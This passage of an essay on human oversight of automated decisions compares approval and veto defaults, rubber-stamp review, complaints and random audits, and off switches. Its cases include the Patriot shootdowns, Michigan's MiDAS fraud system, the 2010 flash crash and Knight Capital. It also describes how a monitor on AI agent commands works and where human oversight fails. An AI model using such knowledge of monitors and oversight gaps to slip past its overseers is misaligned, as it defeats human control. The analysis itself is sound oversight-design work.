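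Governments have made human approval a central safeguard. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, another fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that the vast majority of the evidence suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies ask.

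A ban on solely automated decisions is the easiest to satisfy, since an agency can comply by having someone click to approve them. Officials with discretion have a real choice, but people are bad at telling which recommendations are wrong. Police officers in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. When judges in several American jurisdictions departed from the advice of risk-assessment software, they often did so to detain people it had recommended releasing. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

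Policies that call for meaningful involvement typically require that overseers be able to override the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Judges already have the power to override. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust recommendations more, even incorrect ones, and others in which greater transparency made it harder to detect a model's errors. Automation bias prevents people from weighing all the information.

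Green's strongest example is a 2016 judgment of the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as its score did not determine the sentence. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to consult one that may not change any.

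Much of Green's evidence comes from courts and offices where people had minutes or hours for each case, so more time alone would not make most overseers effective. He does cite an exception to his conclusion. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors of the software that scored calls to their hotline. Green doesn't rule out better forms of oversight, but he wants agencies to produce evidence that a particular form works, and submit it to public review, before they use the algorithm.

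*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a broader review with similar findings, in which Vaccaro and colleagues compared the results of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses came in tasks that required a decision. Adding people made the result worse when the AI was better than they were, but the combination brought gains when it was not. Comparing a team with its better member is a strict test, because a team can fail it and still beat the person working alone. But it is the right test for a government that already has the algorithm and is deciding whether to add an overseer.

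### Telling a decision from a rubber stamp

Wagner calls a process *quasi-automated* if it is essentially automatic and the person in it merely stamps the results. One of his examples is border police who receive the names of suspicious passengers from an algorithm. They are allowed to ignore a name, but Wagner thinks they will search everyone on the list, partly because the police use each search to test whether the algorithm is right. He also cites a figure from the European Union's border agency that a guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate.

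Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. He asks how much time people have for each case, whether they are qualified to judge it, whether they see all the relevant information, and what support they receive in work that is often exhausting or disturbing. He also asks whether the system suits them or they have to adapt to it, and whether they have, and regularly use, the authority to change the outcome. The last criterion is how much liability they bear, since heavy liability may mean the organisation put them there to take the blame.

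Requiring people to disagree with the machine regularly is questionable. If a machine is right 999 times in 1,000, an excellent reviewer will hardly ever overrule it, so she would look like a rubber stamp. Green adds that if an algorithm needs frequent overruling, the agency should repair it or stop using it. Planting known errors among the real cases, as Anthropic did, is a better test, because a reviewer who catches most of them is making decisions even if she rarely overrules the machine.

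Experts can lack authority even when they have enough time. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to adjust students' grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS points out that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Reports in +972 Magazine and Local Call in 2023 and 2024, based on anonymous military sources, describe several of Wagner's warning signs in Israeli targeting in Gaza. As Amoroso and colleagues recount, one source said that automation had increased the number of potential targets produced from 50 a year to 100 a day. Another said that staff spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male. The reports put Lavender's error rate at about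 10%. If the account is accurate, this check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man with no connection to an armed group.

The Israeli army disputes this account. It said in 2024 that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The public cannot check either version. If reviews were as rushed as reported, nothing about the targets themselves would have required it. The figure of 100 targets a day comes from an earlier report and may not apply to Lavender, but at that rate three reviewers working eight-hour shifts could spend ten minutes on each target.

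### One minute in a Patriot battery

The crews of American Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, had much less choice about how long to take over a decision during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the crew's own. On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot.

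According to the British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and to trust the system. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting might have killed them if the object had been a missile.

A minute is long enough to read a warning and decide whether to press a button, but it did not help the Patriot crew because they had little evidence that could contradict the machine. The Tornado did not respond to the electronic identification signal, and the battery had no working link to its headquarters. Stanislav Petrov could at least compare the Soviet warning of 1983 with what he expected of a real attack. A longer veto window would help an operator in the crew's position only if it gave them time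 to get other evidence or gave the machine time to correct itself.

### Which fails more safely?

When nobody is at the desk, approval stops every output and a veto lets every output through. Which is safer depends on the harm that a wrong output does compared with the harm of withholding a right one. Let *p* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *W* the harm done by a wrong one that takes effect, and *M* the harm done by holding back a right one. Without a person, approval costs (1 − *p*)*M* per proposal on average and a veto costs *pW*. Approval is the safer default if

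*pW* > (1 − *p*)*M*.

Suppose one in 1,000 of an AI agent's commands would destroy data worth $50,000, while holding up a good command costs $1. If no one is watching, a veto system, which runs each command unless someone stops it, loses an average of $50 per command. An approval system, which holds each command until someone accepts it, loses about $1. For a ship under missile attack, the veto system is the safer default, because the whole crew may die if a correct shot is held back. The safer default can also change for the same system. Automatic fire makes sense for a Patriot battery facing a barrage of missiles, but it is far more dangerous when most of the objects in the sky are friendly aircraft, because the probability *p* that a shot is wrong is then much higher.

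An analyst who has left her desk approves nothing, but one with 400 cases waiting can either let the queue grow or approve them unread. If her manager counts finished cases, or if she wants to go home, she will probably approve them. Wrong outputs then take effect, as they would under an unattended veto, and the records also show that a person approved each one. Under a veto, an overloaded analyst doesn't reach most cases, and the organisation can count how many took effect without anyone opening them.

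Approval therefore fails safely only if a backlog is tolerable and nobody presses the reviewer to clear it. A benefit office could meet both conditions when deciding whether to cut payments, since the old payment can continue until an official has read the file. A veto suits outputs that are usually right and harmful to delay, but the window has to be long enough for someone to examine the case. This comparison rests on reasoning, since neither Skitka nor Anthropic tested the two defaults against each other on the same system.

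### Sending fewer cases to people

If people check only a small share of the cases, someone has to choose which. The usual proposal is to send them the cases in which the machine is uncertain, but this misses those in which it is confident and wrong, such as when it mistakes a heart attack for something harmless. The EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own abilities, and that a system may register great uncertainty and still carry on if nobody has built in a way to hand the case over. It cites a symptom checker in Britain's National Health Service that failed to detect some serious conditions, including heart attacks.

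Sorting cases by how serious their consequences are avoids part of this problem, because people can usually see what an output would do without knowing whether it is right. New Zealand's public accident insurer, which receives about two million claims a year, announced a system of this kind in 2018. The software can accept a simple claim but can never decline one, and it passes all other claims to staff. Its worst mistake is therefore to pay someone who is not entitled to the money, and nobody loses treatment because of a decision that no person has seen.

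Anthropic combines the two approaches. Its classifier lets ordinary commands run and aims to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. The company still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to systems their customers depend on. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people read the questions when they get fewer and more important ones, though they may also reject a harmless plan because they want something else.

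Even in serious cases, reviewers may learn to approve without thinking if the machine is right 99% of the time. One promising countermeasure, which Green mentions, is to have people form a preliminary judgment before they see the machine's suggestion. This takes about as much work as deciding without a machine, so it is practical only when each person has few cases to review.

### Using a tool despite complacent overseers

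People tend to become less watchful just as a system becomes reliable, a difficulty known as the *control problem*. Overseers stay alert when they catch a system making mistakes every day, and they are hardly needed when it is nearly perfect. The dangerous systems are those in between, which are right often enough that people stop checking them but still make errors that people need to catch. Skitka's computer was already in this range, giving the right instruction for 88 events in 100.

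One response is to accept that training will not remove complacency and choose tools accordingly. For grave decisions, an organisation should then hand a task to a system only if the system is significantly better at it than a skilled person. If no system is that good at the whole task, the organisation can divide it, giving software the parts at which it is clearly superior and leaving people the rest to do themselves, instead of having them watch the software. A weaker tool may still be useful if it has information that people lack and its flaws are obvious enough to keep them wary, but using one calls for great caution because complacency returns as the tool improves.

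Under this condition a complacent overseer does little damage, but only because safety no longer depends on her. The condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because the comparison with people has to measure both the number of errors and the harm they do, using cases like those the system will meet in practice, and someone has to repeat it when those cases change. Even if the condition is met, a company that makes 10 million decisions a day with one error in 1,000 will make 10,000 wrong decisions a day, and nobody will review them before they take effect.

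## What retroactive review can repair

A bank that lets its fraud filter block cards without anyone's approval can still have staff review the blocks later. Staff may use that review to correct past decisions or to improve future ones, and a bank that promises to "review" its automated decisions may mean only one of these.

### From an error to its repair

Someone has to notice a wrong decision before anyone can repair it. A customer whose card is wrongly blocked finds out at the till. A job applicant whom software wrongly rejects learns only that she didn't get an interview, as do applicants it rejects correctly. She may not know that software was involved. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, points out that an organisation can read European data protection law narrowly and not disclose that it used software because a person also took part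 in the decision.

The case then has to reach a reviewer, either because the person affected complains or because an auditor happens to pick it. Complaining takes time and some confidence. In guidance that has since been archived, the Biden White House asked organisations to make complaints easy to file. It also asked them to test whether people who struggle with the automated system can use the complaint procedure, because those people are most likely to need it.

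The reviewer also needs a record of the data the filter used, the score it computed and the threshold at the time. If the bank changes the threshold every month and keeps no old versions, she can judge whether the block looks sensible today but can't tell why the filter made it.

The reviewer must also judge independently and have the power to change the result. European guidelines recommend both, along with access to information other than the machine's output, whether a person steps in before or after the decision. Yet Levitina notes that the people affected have no influence over the quality of their reviewer. A clerk who opens the case and sees "fraud risk 97%" is as exposed to automation bias as the analyst who let the block through. Fear of overriding the system can be as harmful as bias. In one case mentioned in the White House guidance, a hospital's software confused a woman's medication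 history with her dog's, and she could not get pain medication. Even after she tracked down the explanation, her doctors were afraid to override the system, so she went without.

Finally, somebody has to undo the effects and compensate for what they can't undo. Under the guidance, organisations should enter the new decision in every part of the system, reverse the consequences of the old one, and prevent the same error in future. If a bank lifts a block but doesn't correct what it has already reported to a credit agency, other lenders will go on refusing the customer. The bank can refund a late fee, but it can only compensate her for a flight she missed because she couldn't pay for the ticket.

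These steps multiply. Let *q* be the share of wrong decisions that reach a reviewer, *s* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *v* the share of the harm that a correction removes. If every error does about the same harm, the share of the total harm that review repairs is

*q* × *s* × *v*.

A bank with flawless reviewers who see 5% of the errors can therefore repair at most 5% of the harm.

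### What complaints leave standing

Suppose the filter blocks 100,000 payments in a month, 10,000 of them wrongly. If 10% of the wrongly blocked customers complain and 70% of their complaints succeed, the bank corrects 700 errors and leaves 9,300 (93%) uncorrected. If lifting a block removes only half of the harm, because the customer has already abandoned her purchase, complaints repair 3.5% of the total harm.

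The bank would correct more errors by getting more wrongly blocked customers to complain than by improving its reviewers. It would correct 300 more if reviewers upheld every justified complaint, but 1,400 more if 30% of wrongly blocked customers complained and the reviewers stayed as they are. So a bank should probably add a "this was me" button to its app before it trains its complaints staff.

Complaints also give the bank a skewed picture of the filter's mistakes. A business traveller stranded at a hotel desk will call immediately, while someone who speaks little of the bank's language may just pay in cash from then on. If most of the mistakes affect customers who don't call, the bank will receive few complaints and could wrongly conclude that the filter works well.

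### Auditing a random sample

An auditor who samples cases at random can estimate the error rate without relying on complaints. Suppose she examines 1,000 of the month's 100,000 blocks and finds that 100 were wrong. If a share *p* of all blocks are wrong and she samples *n* of them, her estimate will fall within about 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p* 95 times in 100. Here that margin is just under two percentage points, so she can tell the bank that between 8% and 12% of its blocks are wrong, or roughly 8,000 to 12,000 a month. The bank had received 1,000 justified complaints and might have thought these covered most of the errors.

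The audit by itself helps few individual customers. It finds 100 wrong blocks, but the bank has already corrected about seven of them after complaints, so the number of corrected blocks rises from 700 to about 793.

Review can correct many more errors when they share a cause. Suppose 60 of the 100 wrong blocks in the sample affected customers of a supermarket chain that had just changed its payment provider, and that change triggered the fraud filter. The bank can then search its records for all such blocks and lift about 6,000 wrong ones. Including the errors found through complaints and the others in the sample, it corrects about 6,300 errors instead of 700. It has to be careful, because a few thieves will also have used stolen cards in those supermarkets, and lifting every block would let them continue.

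Sampling is much less effective at finding rare errors. If one decision in 10,000 is wrong, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no errors about nine times in ten. An auditor who finds none can be fairly confident only that the error rate is below about three in 1,000. For a company that makes 10 million decisions a day, that could still mean nearly 30,000 wrong decisions a day. If some rare errors are very serious, the auditor should sample more heavily from the kinds of decision in which they could occur.

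The auditor also has to sample payments that the filter let through, because a sample of blocked payments contains none of the thefts the filter missed. She should follow Green's suggestion and judge each case before she sees the filter's score. This is too slow for an analyst with hundreds of cases waiting, but an auditor with a thousand cases a month has time for it.

### Cancelled trades in the crash of 2010

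On 6 May 2010 US stock exchanges began to repair a crash long before anyone understood it. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US futures and securities regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reports that prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes shortly after 2:30 in the afternoon and then recovered. The first intervention came at 2:45:28, when software at the futures exchange CME automatically halted trading for five seconds in the E-mini, a contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, because the next trades threatened to set off a cascade of automatic sell orders. The price rebounded after the pause.

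That halt covered one contract, and some shares kept falling. Bids for shares in the consulting firm Accenture dropped from about $30 to one cent in the seven seconds before 2:47:54. Within one second, some of its shares sold for a cent and others for more than $30. The one-cent bids were "stub quotes", which dealers post to satisfy a rule that they must always offer a price, and don't expect anyone to accept.

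People decided on the repair afterwards. InvestmentNews reported in *No tech or system failures associated with yesterday's decline* that Nasdaq said it had coordinated a process among the exchanges to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices more than 60% away from the last price before the plunge. The exchanges and FINRA, the securities industry's own regulator, cancelled 20,761 of the roughly 7.3 million trades made in those twenty minutes, across 326 securities.

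Trades at less extreme prices stood. If a share had been worth $40, an investor who sold it for $15.60 got it back, while one who sold it for $16.40 lost $23.60. Of the 326 securities, 227 were exchange-traded funds, baskets of investments that people buy and sell like a single share. About 21,700 trades in such funds, counted from figures by CFTC and SEC staff, were made at losses of between 10% and 60%. These trades stood, and they outnumbered all the trades the exchanges cancelled. When only one or a few securities were involved, the exchanges typically set the threshold for cancelling trades at 10% to 20%.

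The exchanges chose 60% after the crash. In *Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2010), an order issued that September, the SEC said the process was not clear or transparent to traders and cited reports that it had added to the day's confusion. BATS, one of the exchanges, said the announcement was late because they had needed time to settle on a percentage.

Cancelling a trade can also harm someone who did nothing wrong. During the crash, a trader might buy 1,000 shares of a fund at $15 while borrowing and selling 1,000 shares of an almost identical fund at $18. Both funds normally cost $40. Her two positions offset each other, and she expects to earn $3,000. The exchange then cancels the purchase because its price was 62.5% below normal, but lets the sale stand because its price was only 55% below. She now has to pay $40 each to buy back the shares she sold at $18, and loses $22,000. Four of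 the nine letters the SEC received on the matter raised this kind of risk and proposed that exchanges keep the trades and adjust the price instead. Other letter writers wanted to prevent such trades.

The SEC approved fixed limits for most such events. If an event affected 20 or more securities, exchanges had to cancel trades at least 30% away from a reference price. For five to nineteen securities, the limit was 10%. SEC chair Mary Schapiro said in an announcement that clear standards allow traders to "better manage their risks". But traders can also exploit fixed limits. One letter warned that someone could deliberately disturb the price of one more security to move the whole event into the category with the looser limit.

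Finding out what had happened took much longer than cancelling the trades. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists a preliminary account on 18 May, the final findings on 30 September and recommendations on 18 February 2011. The official reconstruction of a crash that lasted minutes took nearly five months. Trading took place in microseconds, but CFTC and SEC staff had to collect data in different formats from many firms and exchanges, then check it. According to FOW's article on the final findings, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 and kept selling until 2:51, when prices were already rising.

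The exchanges could repair trades without knowing why they had happened, because they had a precise record of each one and a normal price to compare it with. They could see that a cent was the wrong price for Accenture shares without knowing why the shares had sold for that. Few other automated decisions have such a convenient measure of error.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan stopped making one kind of error almost two years before it finished reviewing the old cases. From October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to find people who had obtained benefits fraudulently and to set their penalties. According to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024), about 40,000 people had been wrongly accused by 2015. The state had bought the system after the recession, when the agency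 owed the federal government $3.8 billion and auditors suspected it was missing millions of dollars in overpayments.

Many accusations were based on a crude calculation. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the quarter's thirteen weeks. A worker might earn $7,800 in the first six weeks, lose her job and claim benefits for the other seven. The agency's calculation would show her earning $600 every week, so she would appear to have worked the whole time and lied about it.

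The accused often had little chance to object. According to the Associated Press (2017), a class-action lawsuit alleged that the system sent questions to online accounts that people never looked at, then factored their silence into the decision. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time, as Open Minds reported in *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Those who did appeal joined a queue that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

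Meanwhile, the agency took money from people's wages and seized their tax refunds. Carr describes people who lost their homes to foreclosure, had their cars repossessed or went bankrupt, and some who still failed credit checks years later. When people challenged the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could offer evidence to support them.

In August 2015, the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone, and it then reviewed the old cases. The 93% error rate that people usually quote for MiDAS comes from an early batch, which the agency made public in December 2016. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the complete review. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and that nobody had appealed. They also reversed 44% of another 22,589 unappealed findings,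 which the computer had started and then referred to an investigator.

The agency said that in most of these reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. The agency had an obvious interest in saying so. But even by its own account, it had accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, and added heavy penalties, when they had at most made a mistake.

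Appeals settled only 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total, while the later review overturned about 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals alone would have left about 90% of the wrong findings in place. The agency corrected the rest because it reviewed every case, under pressure from lawsuits, legislators and the press.

Redress was slow even then. On 11 January 2017 a federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting from the accused until staff had reviewed their cases individually. Six days later the agency took $212.57 from the pay of Jason Doss, a Ford worker. By early February it had taken more than $14,000 from him, Bridge Michigan reported. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the agency owed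 a refund in only 13% of the cases it had reversed that year. It owed none in the rest, often because it had not yet collected anything.

Refunds did not make up for further losses, such as homes. The class action over these losses began in 2015, and the state agreed to settle it for $20 million in October 2022, after the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the claimants could receive damages. A court approved the settlement in January 2024, by which time those affected had waited nearly nine years, by Carr's count. About 3,000 people qualified, for an average of less than $7,000 each. The settlement covered only people whose money the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Many had already used their refunds to pay the lawyers who had recovered the money.

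Much of this repair would have cost Michigan less if the agency had waited to collect until someone had examined the file. It could then have reversed a decision by sending a letter. Instead, each month that review was delayed added seized wages and repossessed cars to what the agency later had to put right, and some of that harm could not be repaired.

### What a reversal rate measures

Online platforms take down posts and suspend accounts in enormous numbers, and much of this work is automated. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge these decisions, first with the platform and then with an independent body outside the courts. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard's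 *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that platforms reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints, at least in part. Both totals cover moderation decisions in general, so they do not show how often platforms reverse automated removals.

The 30% and 39% figures describe only the decisions that people challenged, so they don't measure how often platforms get decisions wrong overall. Two hypothetical platforms illustrate this. Each removes a million posts and has perfect reviewers.

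| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts wrongly removed | 20,000 (2%) | 200,000 (20%) |
| Of their authors, how many complain | 20%, or 4,000 | 1%, or 2,000 |
| Posts rightly removed | 980,000 | 800,000 |
| Of their authors, how many complain | 0.5%, or 4,900 | 0.3%, or 2,400 |
| Share of complaints that succeed | 45% | 45% |
| Wrong removals that stand | 16,000 | 198,000 |

Platform B makes ten times as many errors as platform A and leaves twelve times as many uncorrected, yet both can report that 45% of complaints succeed. B's users may not know that they can complain, or may have given up.

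Reviewers are imperfect too, and the reversal rate depends on who they are. In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the European Commission. MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) reports that one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned more than three-quarters of the platforms' decisions in the period to August 2025. It received nearly 10,000 complaints in that period, found about 3,300 of them within its remit and issued some 1,500 rulings, Courthouse News reported. The reversal rates may be high because these bodies see few cases, mostly from people determined enough to keep complaining, or because outsiders judge more freely than a platform's own staff. To separate these explanations, someone would have to give both kinds of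 reviewer the same random sample of cases.

Some reversals remove a post rather than restore one, as when someone complains that a platform has left hateful material online. A platform may also reverse a decision because the user has supplied new context, so the original decision may have been reasonable at the time.

Michigan provides a rare check on whether people who don't appeal were judged correctly. The state auditor found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. Among people who had not appealed, the later review overturned about 70% of the findings. People who appealed were somewhat more likely to have been wrongly accused, but so had most of those who didn't appeal.

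### What later reviewers can see

Supporters of later review can answer that a reviewer has time and evidence that someone approving or vetoing a fast decision lacks. She can telephone people, wait for documents and compare thousands of cases. The Patriot crew of 2003 had one minute and almost no evidence besides the machine's, whereas an investigator could take months to find out how the system had classified the aircraft.

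Michigan's review partly supports this. In its May 2017 progress report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency gave reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases that had involved both its staff and the computer. In 15% of them, reviewers had reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, relevant information had arrived after the original decision. A single practice, averaging quarterly wages, accounted for 72%. An accused claimant could see that her own wages were wrong, but she could not know that the same calculation had produced errors for thousands of others.

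The staff who first handled these cases were in a position to stop the errors but didn't. This supports later review less than it seems to, because the reviewers had a better rule to apply. The US Department of Labor disallowed the averaging only after the agency had used it, and the original investigators might have done as well as the reviewers with the same rule. The 15% and the 7.5% are a fairer measure of what the passage of time added, though an official who had waited before deciding would have received much of the same information.

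A pattern becomes visible only after the system has made the same mistake many times, but an organisation can reduce that number by shortening the detection delay. Suppose a faulty update suddenly makes half of all blocks wrong. If the auditor who checks 1,000 blocks a month draws her sample at the end of the month, the filter may have wrongly blocked 50,000 payments by then. If she instead checks about 33 blocks every day, which is the same amount of work, she will find 16 or 17 wrong blocks on the first day after the update, where she usually finds three. Customers will still have left their groceries at the till that day, but the bank can lift their blocks the next morning.

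## What an off switch can and cannot do

Once the auditor has found the faulty update, the bank can also switch the filter off before it blocks anyone else. On most days nobody uses the switch. A manager who has never used it may still claim that she controls the filter, and a philosopher's example about a car gives that claim some support.

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt imagined a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. She is happy with its speed and direction, so she never touches the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt held that the car still moves under her guidance, because she is prepared to intervene and can do so "more or less effectively". He used the car as an analogy to explain how a person's actions differ from movements that merely happen to her body. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013), Di Nucci defends the idea and calls guidance a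 passive form of control, meaning that someone can be in control of a thing without doing anything to it. If that is right, the attentive analyst whom Baum and Laux describe, who watches each block and rightly leaves it alone, is in control even though she changes nothing.

Frankfurt's condition requires that the driver be able to intervene effectively, as well as willing to. His driver can see the road at every moment and knows where she wants to go, so she recognises a wrong course as soon as the car takes it. She can reach the brake in about a second, while the car would take a few seconds to reach the ditch. The car cannot disable the brake, and everyone in it is safe once it has stopped at the roadside. She can also steer, whereas someone with only an off switch must either let the system run or halt it.

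Suppose a driver's windscreen showed the road as it had been ten minutes earlier. Her brakes would still work and she would still be willing to use them, but she could no longer use them effectively. Frankfurt's test for control requires that ability, so she would have lost control of the car. A manager who gets a daily report on a filter that screens thousands of payments a minute is in much the same position.

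### Power without information

Someone with a working off switch and no information about the machine can stop it but doesn't know when to. Wiener made this point about machines using the example of locomotor ataxia. A patient with this condition may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but he can't stand up because his limbs don't send back the sensations that would tell him what position he is in. Wiener thought this could disable a person as thoroughly as paralysis.

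Wiener also recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. He remarked that the boy might have drowned before finding the right spell if he had needed to look for it in his master's library. The apprentice knows that something is wrong, but he loses time because he doesn't know how to stop the broom.

In Wiener's third example, which involves no great speed, an automatic factory makes as many bottles as it can. The unsold stock may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have counted the bottles in the warehouse on any afternoon. So people can also lose control of a slow machine if nobody watches the quantity that matters.

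### What a late stop costs

Suppose a system does harm at a steady rate of *r* per minute until someone stops it, and let *c* be the cost of stopping it, including whatever goes wrong while it is off. As before, *d* is the detection delay, *u* is the time a person needs to decide what to do, and *a* is the time she needs to do it. The total loss is

*r* × (*d* + *u* + *a*) + *c*.

For example, a faulty update makes a bank's fraud filter wrongly block 100 payments a minute, and each block costs a customer $20 on average, so *r* is $2,000. The bank notices after 40 minutes, a manager takes 15 minutes to decide, and technicians need five more to shut the filter down. By then, customers have lost $120,000. While the filter is off, thieves steal $30,000 that it would have stopped them from taking, for a total loss of $150,000. An off switch that worked instantly would have saved $10,000, while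 an alarm after ten minutes instead of 40 would have saved $60,000.

The manager could also save time by stopping the filter before she is sure. Suppose she sees an odd rise in blocks and thinks there is a probability *p* that the filter is faulty. If she stops it at once, she pays *c* whether or not it is faulty. If she first takes *u* minutes to find out, and stops it only if it is faulty, she pays *ru* + *c* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. On average, stopping at once is cheaper if

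*p* > *c* / (*c* + *ru*).

In the example, *c* and *ru* are both $30,000, so she should stop the filter as soon as she thinks a fault is more likely than not. If a fault instead did $10 million of harm a minute and a stop cost $1 million, the harm over a 15-minute investigation would be $150 million. She should then stop the system even if she thought there was only a 1% chance of a fault.

These sums treat *r* and *c* as fixed. In practice both can grow while people are still deciding, as one trading firm discovered.

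### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the American brokerage Knight Capital lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of an error that lasted about 45 minutes. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order-routing software, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In the last days of July, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that ran SMARS, but a technician missed one of them. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once activated it. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped the function once an order was complete, and it never retested the function. When trading opened on 1 August, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders for shares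 that customers had already received. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight had a chance to catch the error before it cost anything. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

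Even so, senior staff at Knight saw at the open that a large position was building up in one of the firm's accounts. They could not quickly tell where the trades came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. The monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight left the router trading while its technicians looked for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers then began to run the old function too.

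At an average of about $10 million a minute, this was a very expensive way to look for a fault. Disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to roughly $50 million, and perhaps less, since the failed remedy added to the errors later on. (The average is only a rough guide, because Knight's loss depended on the prices at which it could get rid of the shares.)

To disconnect the router, however, staff had to know that it was at fault. They could have disconnected the whole firm with almost no diagnosis, but that would have stopped far more trading. The router handled about 1% of all trading in listed US shares, and Knight as a whole about 10%. An off switch for a single component limits the disruption, but people need to know which component has failed before they can use it. The SEC does not say whether anyone at Knight weighed these options that morning. It found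 that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Stopping the router did not undo the trades. Knight was left with a net $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks that it had not meant to buy, and it had sold a net $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it did not own. Every minute of delay had made these positions larger and more expensive to exit.

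Knight's review of an earlier error could have helped, but the company drew too narrow a lesson from it. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used test data by mistake to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system responsible and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### When stopping is not safe

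Knight could at least have stopped trading without putting anyone in physical danger, but pilots have to keep flying the aircraft while they look for a fault.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and software repeatedly pushed the nose down by using an electric motor to move part of the tail. The pilots of the second aircraft, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, disconnected the motor with the cut-out switches. This stopped the software from moving the tail, but pilots normally use the same motor to bring the nose back up. The tail stayed where the software had left it, and the pilots had to move it with a hand wheel. At the speed they were flying, the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. They switched the motor back on, the software pushed the nose down again,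 and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that pilots might be able to press "the big red button" and override the automation, but that it was an open question whether this gave them enough control to fly the aircraft. On flight 302, the switches halted the software but did not give the pilots enough control, because they also needed a working way to fly the aircraft without it.

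In the formula, *c* was enormous, and it had grown with every second that the software pushed the nose down. Other systems carry a milder form of this risk. If a hospital turns off the software that calculates drug doses, nurses who haven't worked out a dose by hand for years have to do so that night, and turning it off is safe only if they calculate correctly. A benefit office is better placed, because it can halt its software and keep paying everyone last month's amount until officials find the fault.

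### The attack on Hugging Face

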